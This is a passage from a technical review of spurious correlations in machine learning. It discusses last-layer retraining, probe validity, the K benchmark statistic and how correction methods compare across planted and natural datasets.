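| CelebA | Gender | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| MNLI | Negation words | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| CivilComments | Identity terms | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

The results were within about 3 points of group DRO's. Group DRO trains the whole network to do well on its worst group and needs group labels for the entire training set. The averages fell because they give most weight to the groups where the cue helps.

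ImageNet contains many birds, so the networks may have learned about birds before they were trained on Waterbirds. But Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results without pretraining when they used Dominoes, a dataset whose images have two halves. The top half shows the cue, a 0 or a 1. The bottom half shows the intended feature, which is a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the version.

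When the halves always matched in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group in all three versions. A new last layer could still identify the bottom half with high accuracy when it showed digits or clothes, but not when it showed cars or trucks. The 0% score therefore did not show which networks had learned a usable representation of the bottom half. When 1% or 5% of the training examples were exceptions, a new last layer worked well in all three versions.

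Blanking out the cue would have been a less reliable check here. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a black top half looks more like a 1, and the network may still base its answer on the top half.

### How much retraining recovers

In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) found that retraining the last layer helped less on Waterbirds with networks trained from scratch, raising accuracy on the conflict groups from 67.4% to 73.3%. Group DRO reached only 76.7%, so the main limit was probably how much a network can learn about birds from so few pictures.

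They also measured how much a retrained network still depends on the cue, using a version of Dominoes with a digit next to a photograph of an object. They replaced the object with one from another picture and recorded how much the output changed, then did the same with the digit. The object accounted for 69.9% of the total change after ordinary training, 81.6% after retraining the last layer, and 95.6% in a network trained on pictures in which the digit carried no information. Retraining closed a little less than half of the gap between the first and last figures.

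Chew and Wang attribute the rest mostly to a step just before the last layer, where the network averages each feature over the whole picture. If a feature responds to the object in one place and to the digit in another, averaging combines both responses into one number, so the last layer can't use one without the other. When they replaced the average with a module trained to weight locations, the object's share rose to 95.2%. When they trained the same kind of module to identify the digit instead, the object's share was 6.1%. What a network seems to have learned therefore depends partly on how researchers read out its features.

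Training conditions can also affect the result. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares two common training algorithms, Adam and SGD, on the same artificial data using a small three-layer network. A new last layer recovered more of the intended feature after training with Adam than with SGD.

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, describe a failure that looked like a basic inability. They trained small networks on a task with many irrelevant inputs but no planted cue. The networks scored about 50% on the hardest cases, which is chance level, in all 20 training configurations. When they kept all the inputs but froze the weights attached to the irrelevant ones, accuracy rose to between 68% and 71% with the three algorithms they tested.

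Hiding the irrelevant inputs after normal training did not help. Zhang and Liu point out that even this failure does not prove the network lacked the information, because a different readout might recover it. A network that recognizes birds against a gray background has probably learned about birds, but failure on a similar test would be only weak evidence that it has not.

### An accurate probe may detect something else

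The new last layer is a linear probe trained to predict the label. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show that an accurate probe need not detect what its name suggests. They used an image network pretrained on ImageNet and 148 kinds of object. For horses, the procedure was as follows:

1. They trained a probe to distinguish 50 pictures with a horse from 50 without one.
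2. They ran it on more pictures without horses and collected 50 that it mistook for pictures with a horse.
3. They trained a second probe with these 50 mistakes labeled "horse".
4. They tested both probes on new pictures, half of which contained a horse.

Averaged over all the objects, the ordinary probes scored 81% and the probes trained on mistakes scored 74%; guessing would score 50%. The probes trained on mistakes had never seen an example of their object, yet they beat guessing by 24 points, compared with 31 for the ordinary probes. The two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would mean the same direction). For comparison, the probes for sinks and toilets had a similarity of 0.44.

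Pictures showed that the car probe responded to roads and vegetation. The building probe often responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps because those corners tend to show sky in outdoor scenes.

These numbers do not show that three quarters of the ordinary probe's advantage came from scenery. A probe may mistake a cow for a horse because their legs and coats look similar, and a probe that uses legs is partly right. Each ordinary probe also had only 100 training pictures, which leaves many ways to separate the two classes.

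Probes for text have similar problems. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes that estimate how well language learners write. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the true level, the probes beat a baseline by 0.141 on texts from familiar collections but by only 0.043 on texts from new ones. The paper suggests that the probes relied on the language and topic of the texts.

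*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) examines a sentiment probe. The feature with the largest coefficient was almost equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it indicated that a text was a film review rather than whether the reviewer liked the film.

### Telling the two readings apart

The probe results are consistent with those on last-layer retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues trained and tested the new last layer on data in which the background did not predict the bird. A layer that used only the background would have scored 50% on average and less in its worst group, so it could not have reached 92.9%. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used equal numbers of pictures with and without a horse but did not balance the scenery, so grass could still predict a horse.

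Retraining on balanced data therefore shows that the earlier layers contain some predictor of the label besides the planted cue. It does not show that this predictor is the intended feature. If waterbirds were usually larger in the pictures than landbirds, for example, the new layer could use size. Three checks would help to decide:

| Check | If the probe detects the intended feature | If it detects something that goes with it |
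|---|---|---|
| Show it typical surroundings without the object | It rarely reports the object | It often reports the object |
| Replace only the object | Its output changes | Its output barely changes |
| Find the regions that drive its output | They lie on the object | They lie mostly elsewhere |

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose a measurement of the third kind, which compares those regions with the object's outline. They also suggest checking whether a probe's answers stay the same when the picture is altered.

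None of these checks shows whether the original network used the feature. To find out, researchers have to change the network's activations and watch its output. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues moved activations slightly in the direction of their dog probe, which made the network's dog classes more likely in about 70% of cases. An irrelevant direction should do so in about half. The network's output therefore depended on the direction the probe found, although that direction may also have represented things that appear alongside dogs.

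To check whether a network learned the feature from the planted data, researchers can also retrain the last layer of a copy saved before that training. If the copy is just as accurate, the network had already learned the feature in pretraining.

### A failure may have nothing to do with the cue

The network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on gray backgrounds scored 75.2% on birds with scenery, barely above the 73.8% scored by the network trained with a 95% link. It could not have learned the planted link from its training pictures, because they contained no scenery. The unfamiliar scenery probably lowered its accuracy. A researcher who saw only its worst-group accuracy might wrongly conclude that it had learned to use the background.

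A better comparison is with the network trained on the same kinds of scenery without the planted link. It scored 91.9%, so the link explains most of the drop to 73.8%.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, studied a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. A colored patch was stuck to the patient's skin in 46% of the benign training pictures and in none of the malignant ones. To test the network on the missing combination, the researchers copied patches onto some of the malignant pictures. The table shows accuracy in percent.

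| Group | Ordinary training | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch added | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Accuracy on malignant lesions was low after ordinary training, but no lower with a patch than without one. If patches had strongly pushed the network toward the answer "benign", adding them should have caused more mistakes. A simpler explanation for the low accuracy is that the training set had 14,445 benign pictures and only 1,914 malignant ones, which favors that answer.

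The retraining set had equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions. After retraining, the network was more accurate on malignant lesions and less accurate on benign ones, as one would expect if it had simply become more likely to answer "malignant". The rise in worst-group accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8% is therefore poor evidence that the network had stopped using patches.

### A pass does not show that the classifier learned the rule

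Le and colleagues found direct signs that the retrained network still used the patches. Maps of the regions that influenced its answers sometimes highlighted a patch as well as the lesion. Some of the retained units responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch instead when there was one. The researchers caution that such maps may be inaccurate.

After retraining, the network was more accurate on pictures with a patch than on those without, by 18 points for benign lesions and 13 for malignant ones. One possible reason is that all the malignant patches were copies, including those in the retraining set, while the benign ones were original. A network that could tell copied patches from original ones could use the difference to identify the class. The paper does not test this explanation, but copying patches onto benign lesions in the same way would test it.

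Reversing the planted cue would not reveal that a classifier also relies on a second, accidental cue, because the second cue still points to the right answer. A pass rules out only strong reliance on the cues that the test varies. The best remedy is to collect or build the test data differently from the training data, so that the two are less likely to share accidental cues.

A model may also pass because it cannot detect the planted cue, which may be why ordinary training did well on digits with small colored patches. An experimenter can check for this by training the same kind of model to predict the cue. If that model fails, the original pass does not show that the classifier would ignore a cue it could detect. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the Waterbirds task in this way, so that the network had to identify the background and the bird was the misleading feature.

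Finally, researchers may have used test data to select the model. The IRM networks, for example, ignored color only under settings chosen that way. Separate validation data does not remove the problem entirely. Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly all methods for dealing with spurious correlations rely on examples with known groups to choose their settings, so someone must already know the cue.

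### When the training data fit both rules

When the planted correlation is perfect, there is a more basic objection to calling a failure an error. In Dominoes with perfectly matched halves, a network that answers by the top half scores 0% on conflict examples because the researchers chose the bottom half as the intended feature. If they had chosen the top half, the same network, trained on the same data and giving the same answers, would have scored 100%.

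Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set, so the examples do not fully specify the one developers have in mind. On this view, the test measures only which rule the learner prefers, and the experimenter judges which rule is correct. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* contrasts this kind of measurement with earlier work, which mostly treated such results as a limit on what models can do.

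A good argument on the other side is that a task can include more than its training examples. If a prompt asks a language model to separate code from prose and the model separates Spanish from English, it has failed to follow an instruction it could have used. This argument doesn't apply to a model that only has to answer "X" or "Y", or to an image network whose classes are just numbers.

A failure can also have bad consequences even when the data were ambiguous. An example from the 2026 experiment's write-up is a sycophancy detector. If every sycophantic reply in its training data was addressed to a user seeking validation, the detector may learn to recognize such users and miss sycophancy toward everyone else. It would then be a bad detector, but the developer could not have expected the examples alone to prevent this.

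A third argument is that the model is overconfident. A learner with no reason to prefer either rule should be about 50% sure when they disagree. In the contests between text features, however, the fine-tuned model assigned probabilities above 99.6% to its answers on two sample conflict passages. If a coin toss decided which rule was correct, the usual training loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label) would average about 2.8 for a model that is 99.6% sure and 0.7 for one that is 50% sure. This criticism does not depend on which rule is right. A learner may have grounds for preferring the simpler rule, but they would have to be very strong to justify such certainty.

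Whether "error" is a fair description therefore depends on how well each rule fits the training data:

| Training data | Better-fitting rule | What following the cue means |
|---|---|---|
| The cue has exceptions and the intended feature has none, as in Waterbirds | Intended feature | The learner did not make full use of the evidence |
| Neither has exceptions, as in perfectly matched Dominoes | Neither | The learner preferred one of two fitting rules |
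| The intended feature has more exceptions than the cue, as in Colored MNIST | Cue | The learner did what its training objective rewarded |

The case for calling a failure a learning error is strongest in the first row. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) studies tasks of this type and notes that a learner can use the conflict examples to avoid the cue. In the other two rows, a classifier that fails may still be unfit for its purpose, but the remedy is to change the data, the instructions or the training objective.

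### Informativeness and invariance

So far, "spurious" has meant that the link between a feature and the label can change while the rule stays the same. Researchers also use other definitions, which can differ on whether a given word in the input is spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, compares two of them. A feature is informative if knowing it changes the probabilities of the labels. The label is invariant to a feature if changing only that feature never changes the label.

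Eisenstein's toy example consists of short restaurant reviews, each with a dish, a verb such as "was" or "wasn't", and a description. The label is the reviewer's opinion. Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, and the four combinations have these probabilities:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Sushi | 0.10 | 0.40 |

If 80% of pizza reviews are positive, the dish helps predict a review's label. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review doesn't change the opinion it expresses, so the label stays the same. Like a planted cue, the dish is correlated with the label but doesn't determine it.

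The reverse can happen with negation. Suppose these four kinds of review are equally common:

| | "delicious" | "disappointing" |
|---|---|---|
| "was" | Positive | Negative |
| "wasn't" | Negative | Positive |

Half of the reviews containing "wasn't" are positive, and so are half of those containing "delicious". Neither word predicts the label on its own, but changing either one reverses the opinion. A classifier that ignored "wasn't" because it did not predict the label on its own would be right only half the time.

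Eisenstein is responding to Gardner and colleagues, who proposed treating every correlation between a single word and the label as spurious. Under that proposal, "delicious" is spurious in any data set where it appears more often in positive reviews, as it normally does. Balancing the data until no word is informative would require an exact mix of dishes, negations and descriptions, which becomes less plausible as the language gets richer.

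The examples also show why counting words can't identify which correlations are spurious. "Pizza" and "delicious" may predict a positive label equally well, and only someone who knows what the words mean can tell that "delicious" is the one that matters. Eisenstein concludes that any useful definition needs this kind of knowledge about the task. The two definitions are still related in practice, because the popularity of a dish is more likely to change between data sets than the meaning of "delicious".

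Invariance doesn't distinguish "wasn't" from "delicious", since changing either word can change the label, although most people would say that only "delicious" expresses an opinion. Someone who wants a classifier to treat negation differently needs a reason other than invariance.

### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) argues that a good model has to use many of the cues that researchers call spurious. (This is a different group from the one that sorted photographs with CLIP.) In one example, the first sentence describes an amount that grows over time, and the second says that it will not grow. The sentences contradict each other, but deleting "not" removes the contradiction. The word is therefore necessary for the label in this example, but it isn't sufficient in general, because many sentences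 with "not" contradict nothing. A director's name in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient for the review's label.

A model should therefore ignore the director's name but not the negation. If deleting "not" changes its answer, the model may be reasoning correctly. It would be wrong to predict a contradiction from "not" alone, whatever the rest of the text means.

Joshi and colleagues repeatedly removed information about one of two features from RoBERTa's internal representation. The first feature was word overlap between two sentences, which is often necessary for deciding whether one follows from the other. The second was two exclamation marks that they had planted as an irrelevant cue. Removing the overlap information sharply lowered accuracy on conflict examples, but removing the exclamation mark information made little difference. A method that erases every suspected cue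 can therefore make a model worse.

They also found that a gap in accuracy between groups need not come from a spurious correlation in training. They trained RoBERTa only on sentence pairs with high word overlap, balanced so that overlap did not predict the label. The model still did badly on pairs with low overlap, especially when the second sentence followed from the first. The two groups may require different knowledge. Pairs with high overlap may require knowing that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same, while pairs with low overlap may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. The same experiment with exclamation marks showed no large gap.

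A fair test of negation would keep "not" and change the rest of the text so that the correct label changes. But the new words and constructions may themselves cause errors, and different tests of word overlap have given very different scores for the same model. UNMASK instead removes the negation and rewords the text so that the label stays the same. A change in the prediction is then harder to justify, although the new wording may still cause part of it.

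Joshi and colleagues also define spurious features very broadly. Strictly, a feature is spurious unless it is sufficient for the label in every context, and they concede that almost no word meets this standard. In practice, it is more useful to ask whether a feature is necessary, because that determines whether a model should ignore it.

### Four reasons for calling a correlation spurious

Bell and Wang surveyed 287 machine-learning papers to find out what researchers mean by "spurious". They found four common reasons for objecting to a correlation, and very few papers that used a causal definition. A paper could be counted in more than one category.

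| Why the correlation is undesirable | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It does not hold on new data | 126 | 44% |
| It is not relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Using it can cause harm | 80 | 28% |
| A person would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

These reasons can conflict. Bell and Wang point out that the range of the tides predicts how bright the night is, because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not change the light, so the correlation is not causal, but it will hold on new data and could be useful for prediction. A model could also use a correlation that no person would notice and still be reliable.

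The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, that it may not hold in new data, is incomplete unless researchers specify the new data, because no correlation holds in every conceivable data set. A classifier that relies on backgrounds may work well on photographs from another city but not on those from another continent.

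## Whether results on one planted dataset carry over to another

A correction method that stops a network from relying on backgrounds in Waterbirds may not help a network that classifies X-rays. Developers often choose a method by its score on a benchmark, which is a data set with a way of scoring methods on it. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best-scoring methods often differ between common benchmarks.

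### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

Bell and colleagues used published results for 22 training methods in SubpopBench, a software library for comparing such methods, to calculate how strongly the methods' worst-group accuracies correlated between benchmarks. The correlation was only mild between Waterbirds and CelebA. It was negative between Waterbirds and NICO++, a set of photographs of objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass, rock or water. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

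Scores near the maximum don't explain the disagreement here. The methods averaged 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, with similar standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points. Rankings can become meaningless when all methods approach the maximum score, and Lynch and colleagues made Spawrious partly because older benchmarks had this problem.

The best method can also change on the same benchmark. Bell and colleagues reran the methods, trying 16 random settings for each and training the best setting with three random seeds. This time LISA, which trains on blends of examples, did best on Waterbirds.

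### Three requirements

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark of correction methods:

1. Ordinary training (ERM) must fail on some group. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found that carefully tuned ERM matched specialized methods across seven data sets, and a benchmark on which ERM treats all groups equally well gives those methods nothing to correct.
2. Different methods must get different scores, or the benchmark can't rank them.
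3. The benchmark must agree with similar benchmarks more than with dissimilar ones. This is called convergent validity, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the same idea to 56 AI benchmarks.

They measure the first by the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups, and the second by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods. For the third, they define two benchmarks as similar if the spurious correlation makes both tasks harder by the same amount. They measure that amount with a statistic called K.

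### The K statistic

To calculate K, the researchers train the same kind of model twice. One model learns by ERM. For the other, they weight each training example in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so that following the cue no longer pays. On Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land gets a weight of 4,795/56, or about 86, while each landbird on land gets about 1.4. K compares how well the two models explain the labels of the worst group in the test set:

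```
          P(labels of the worst group | its inputs, reweighted model)
K = log  ─────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
          P(labels of the worst group | its inputs, ERM model)
```

A waterbird on land might get the right label with a probability of 20% from the ERM model and 60% from the reweighted model. That picture would contribute ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.1 to K. The formula sums over the whole group, but the published values are so small that they are presumably averages per example. If so, the K of 1.32 for Waterbirds means that the reweighted model typically gives the right label 3.7 times the probability that the ERM model does.

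A high K means that the model's use of the cue hurts the worst group and that penalizing this use helps. A K of zero means the penalty makes no difference. The model may not be using the cue, or reweighting may fail to stop it. When K is negative, as on NICO++ (−0.47), the reweighted model does worse on the group that reweighting was meant to help, possibly because large weights on a few examples encourage a network to memorize them.

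A more common measure of a spurious correlation is the mutual information between the label Y and the cue A, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other:

I(Y; A) = Σ P(y, a) · log [P(y, a) / (P(y) · P(a))]

In Colored MNIST, where color matches the label in 85% of the pooled training images, the mutual information between label and color is 0.27 nats. If a developer converts the images to gray before training, the network can't use color, but the mutual information stays the same because it is calculated only from the labels and the recorded colors. K would be close to zero, since neither model would receive color information.

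Bell and colleagues consider three factors important: how often the cue and the label go together, how easily a model can detect the cue, and how easily it can learn the intended feature. Mutual information covers only the first. The other two depend on the model, so K does too.

### Scores for five benchmarks

The table gives results for five of the benchmarks. ImageNetBG contains photographs from nine broad classes, and the cue is each class's typical background. The two middle columns show standard deviations in percentage points. A convergent validity of 0.41 means that a benchmark's correlation with others falls by 0.41 for each unit of difference in K.

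| Benchmark | K | ERM's accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy across methods | Convergent validity | Best method and its worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 | LISA, 87.0% |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 | Deep feature reweighting, 87.8% |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 | LISA, 71.1% |
| MNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 | Group DRO, 75.6% |
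| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 | CRT, 78.2% |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG meets none of the requirements and that MNLI does not meet the third. They stress that they are not criticizing MNLI, whose creators did not design it to test correction methods.

The verdicts on ImageNetBG and MNLI both have weaknesses. SubpopBench has no background labels for ImageNetBG, so it uses the classes as groups. ERM may be equally accurate on all nine classes and still fail on unusual backgrounds within each. MNLI's score must include comparisons with image benchmarks, because the only other text benchmark was CivilComments and a single comparison can't show how agreement changes with K. But the paper used different base models for images and text, and it warns against comparing K between base models.

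The high score for Waterbirds may also be partly due to Citybirds, a copy of it that the researchers made with urban and rural backgrounds. The two have the same K and would be expected to rank methods similarly. The paper also sets no cutoffs. ImageNetBG fails the second requirement with a spread of 2.16 points, while the researchers' own set of animals and plants passes with 2.96.

### Checking K

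Bell and colleagues altered Waterbirds and CelebA to see whether K would change as it should:

| Change | Effect on K | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger link between cue and label | Rises | The cue is more useful in training |
| Noise over the background | Falls | The cue is harder to detect |
| Noise over the bird | Rises | The intended feature is harder to detect |
| Random errors in the cue labels | Becomes less informative | Reweighting works with the wrong groups |

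They made the first change to both data sets and the others only to Waterbirds. The first change affected mutual information, but adding noise over the background or the bird did not. Replacing reweighting with group DRO gave nearly the same values of K (correlation 0.97), and changing the learning rate or batch size also made little difference.

In the dataset of animals and plants, the cue was whether a photograph came from Asia or Europe. A simple classifier using a pretrained network's features could not tell the two regions apart, so the cue should have been nearly useless, and K was only 0.22.

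The main limitation of K, shown in the last row of the table, is that it measures only a cue that someone has already labeled. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, a 2021 workshop paper, found that even the group labels in standard benchmarks do not fully capture the spurious correlations present. A benchmark can therefore have a low K and still contain an unlabeled cue that misleads models.

### Household photographs from different regions

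Bell and colleagues suggest that a developer with a new dataset calculate its K, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that did best on that benchmark. They tested this on Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world. The task was to recognize 42 kinds of object, and the groups were geographic regions.

NICO++ was the benchmark closest to Dollar Street. The best method on NICO++, which concentrates on examples that the model finds hard, reached a worst-group accuracy of 59.25% on Dollar Street, compared with 58.65% for the method with the best average over all benchmarks and 58.81% for the one with the best average over valid benchmarks. A gain of at most 0.6 points is too small to tell us much about whether to choose a method by its results on the closest benchmark. Dollar Street's low K may be more useful, because it suggests that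 spurious correlations are not the main reason why image models do worse on photographs from some regions.

They also treated seven of the benchmarks as if they were new data sets. Counting Dollar Street, the closest benchmark led to the best method, or one tied for best, in five of eight cases. But it led to a poor choice for MetaShift, a set of photos of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, where the chosen method scored 72.3% and simple resampling scored 80.0%. The methods chosen this way averaged 71.8% over all eight data sets, while resampling every time would have averaged 72.3%.

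Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, had more success with a similar idea. They resampled CelebA into 720 tasks that differed in size, in the strength of the planted correlation and in other imbalances, then trained a small network to choose one of five training methods based on a description of the task. On new tasks made from MetaShift, the network's choice was within five points of the best method 80.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random choices.

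Rules for choosing a method that are learned on one planted dataset can carry over to another, although the practical gain was small. On the MetaShift tasks, the chosen methods had a worst-group error of 39.0%, compared with 40.1% for always discarding examples from the larger groups. Choosing a method based on the most similar past tasks, which is closer to what Bell and colleagues propose, worked much less well. It found a suitable method 38.6% of the time on CelebA tasks, compared with 75.0% for the trained network.

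Jiang and Teney's results also suggest why benchmarks disagree. Discarding examples worked best when the correlation was strong and the data set was not too small, while ERM was among the best options when imbalances were mild. A benchmark's ranking may therefore depend on its size and the strength of its correlation as much as on the quality of the methods.

Even benchmarks with the same name can differ in how much a correction method could improve on ERM. On the original Colored MNIST, ERM did far worse on the test set than a network trained on gray images. In a version from *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), with 2,000 training images, ERM scored 90.0% and the gray-image network only 93.0%.

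### From artificial text to natural text

In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) in three steps, each more natural than the last. The task was always to decide how two texts are related. In the first step, the texts were single letters, and one "entailed" the other if they were the same. The cue was an extra letter that matched the label in 80% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the second step, they added artificial markers to real sentence pairs. In the third, they used cues that the real pairs already contained, such as telltale wording in the second sentence. They identified conflict examples with a model that received only the cue.

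The table shows performance on conflict examples, in percent. The last row gives F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms. The other rows give accuracy.

| Text | Cue | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Extra letter | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Natural | Planted marker | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| Natural | Wording of the second sentence | 62.6 | 65.1 |
| Natural | Word overlap | 62.7 | 64.1 |

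The advantage of invariant risk minimization (IRM) over empirical risk minimization (ERM) shrank from 100 points to 4.3 with a planted marker in real text, and to 2.5 and 1.5 with natural cues. The last two differences are about as large as the variation between random seeds, or smaller. IRM also did no better than ERM on two outside test sets built to expose reliance on such cues.

Most of the drop came when the text became natural, while the cue was still artificial. This step also changed which feature was the better predictor. In the letter task, the researchers had flipped 25% of the training labels, so the cue was right more often than the rule. In the real sentences, a model without the markers was about 90% accurate, and the markers were right only 80% of the time. ERM was therefore less likely to rely on the cue, which left less for IRM to correct. The experiment shows that a perfect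 score on an artificial task poorly predicts performance on real text, but it doesn't isolate the effect of using a natural cue.

### Eight planted data sets and one natural one

A more recent comparison includes both planted correlations and one that the researchers neither created nor strengthened. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, applied five correction methods to the same biased image networks. They planted correlations in four image collections, with two versions of each. The cues were background brightness, the opacity of a watermark, gender, and the color cast of tissue images from different hospitals. Each version had 800 training images, with eight in the smallest group.

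The dataset with a naturally occurring spurious correlation was Follicles, a set of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles. The task is to tell resting follicles from growing ones by their layers of cells. Growing follicles are usually larger, and classifying by size alone would give the right answer for 82% of the images.

Besides group DRO and deep feature reweighting, the study tested three methods that use explanations of the network's behavior. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's activations that represents the cue and removes it. RR-ClArC penalizes the network for sensitivity to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates altered pictures that change the network's prediction. A teacher identifies those whose true class is unchanged, and the network trains on them with the correct label.

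The table shows the gain in average group accuracy, which is the unweighted mean of the accuracies in the four groups. The first column of figures is an average over the eight planted versions, calculated from the paper's results.

| Method | Mean gain on planted data, in points | Gain on Follicles, in points |
|---|---|---|
| CFKD | 20.4 | 11.4 |
| RR-ClArC | 15.2 | 7.3 |
| P-ClArC | 11.4 | 4.1 |
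| Group DRO | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 3.4 | 10.2 |

CFKD ranked first on both kinds of data. Unlike the other methods, it had a teacher, a network trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert. Deep feature reweighting ranked last on the planted data but second on Follicles.

Delzer and Bender attribute the difference mainly to the balanced training data rather than to natural cues. Deep feature reweighting had only 32 balanced pictures to train on in each planted set, compared with 372 for Follicles. In most of the planted sets, the network had already memorized those 32, so retraining hardly changed it. The Follicles test set is also small, with about a dozen pictures in its smallest group. Misclassifying one of those pictures changes average group accuracy by about two points, which is more than the difference between the top two methods.

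The ranking changed again when the researchers replaced the true group labels with estimates from SpRAy, which groups pictures by the regions that influenced the network's answers. On Follicles, RR-ClArC fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. P-ClArC rose from 76.6% to 78.3% and overtook deep feature reweighting, which fell to 76.1%. SpRAy was consistently accurate only for background brightness, the simplest cue, and could not produce usable labels for gender. A developer who suspects an accidental cue but has no labels for it may therefore get a different ranking from the published one.

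### Whether planted cues resemble accidental ones

Some accidental cues look much like planted ones, such as a colored patch or a hospital tag, because they are also distinct objects in the image. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model for recognizing collapsed lungs in medical images. Many of the images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to rely on it. Such a model could miss patients not yet treated.

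There is also encouraging evidence from a related problem. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared image models' performance on artificially damaged pictures with their performance in real adverse conditions. The two sets of scores correlated at about 0.7 to 0.86, depending on the measure. But the damage doesn't point a model toward a wrong label, so this result may not apply to planted cues.

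Most planted data sets have one designated cue, while real images can have several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) reports multiple shortcuts in ImageNet, in face data and in chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, and warns that making a model rely less on one shortcut could make it rely more on another. To study this, the paper introduces a set of car pictures with two planted cues, the background and an accompanying object.

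Datasets with planted cues can also contain accidental ones. Delzer and Bender found a black bar on a few tissue images, all from the same class, and a link between hair color and background color in their sample of CelebA. Both arose by chance in small samples.

Planted cues may also be unusually simple. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* argues that the cues in Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds are simple and shift strongly between training and test, which favors methods that use group labels in a way that subtler shifts may not. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a related trade-off for designers, in which cues that people can easily see are often less complex. It adds that difficulty also depends on the method. Group DRO can't correct a model if the cue is in every example, but a method in which a person marks the cue as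 irrelevant could easily do so.

Researchers disagree about how much harm spurious correlations do in practice. On many benchmarks that include new data differing naturally from the training data, models that are more accurate on the ordinary test set are also more accurate on the new data. This pattern, called "accuracy on the line", would be surprising if the more accurate models owed their lead to cues that fail on the new data. Some researchers have concluded that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

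Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the benchmarks are at fault. They derive the conditions under which a change in the data reveals a classifier's reliance on a spurious feature, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading data sets they audited still showed accuracy on the line, so good results on them are weak evidence of how a classifier will perform when a cue reverses.

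In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched such benchmarks for examples that break the pattern. They found coherent subsets, some with more than half of the test data, on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Because their method looks for these subsets, the results show that the failures exist but not how often a user would meet them.

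*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested models that answer questions about pictures, using cases where errors could be attributed to spurious correlations. The best model scored 37.9%, which suggests that spurious correlations can also mislead large pretrained models whose training data nobody has deliberately biased.

In their audit, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks use data from before and after an event that changed a correlation, such as a pandemic. In such data, the cue and the change in its correlation with the label would both occur naturally, but researchers would still have to find out which other features changed at the same time.
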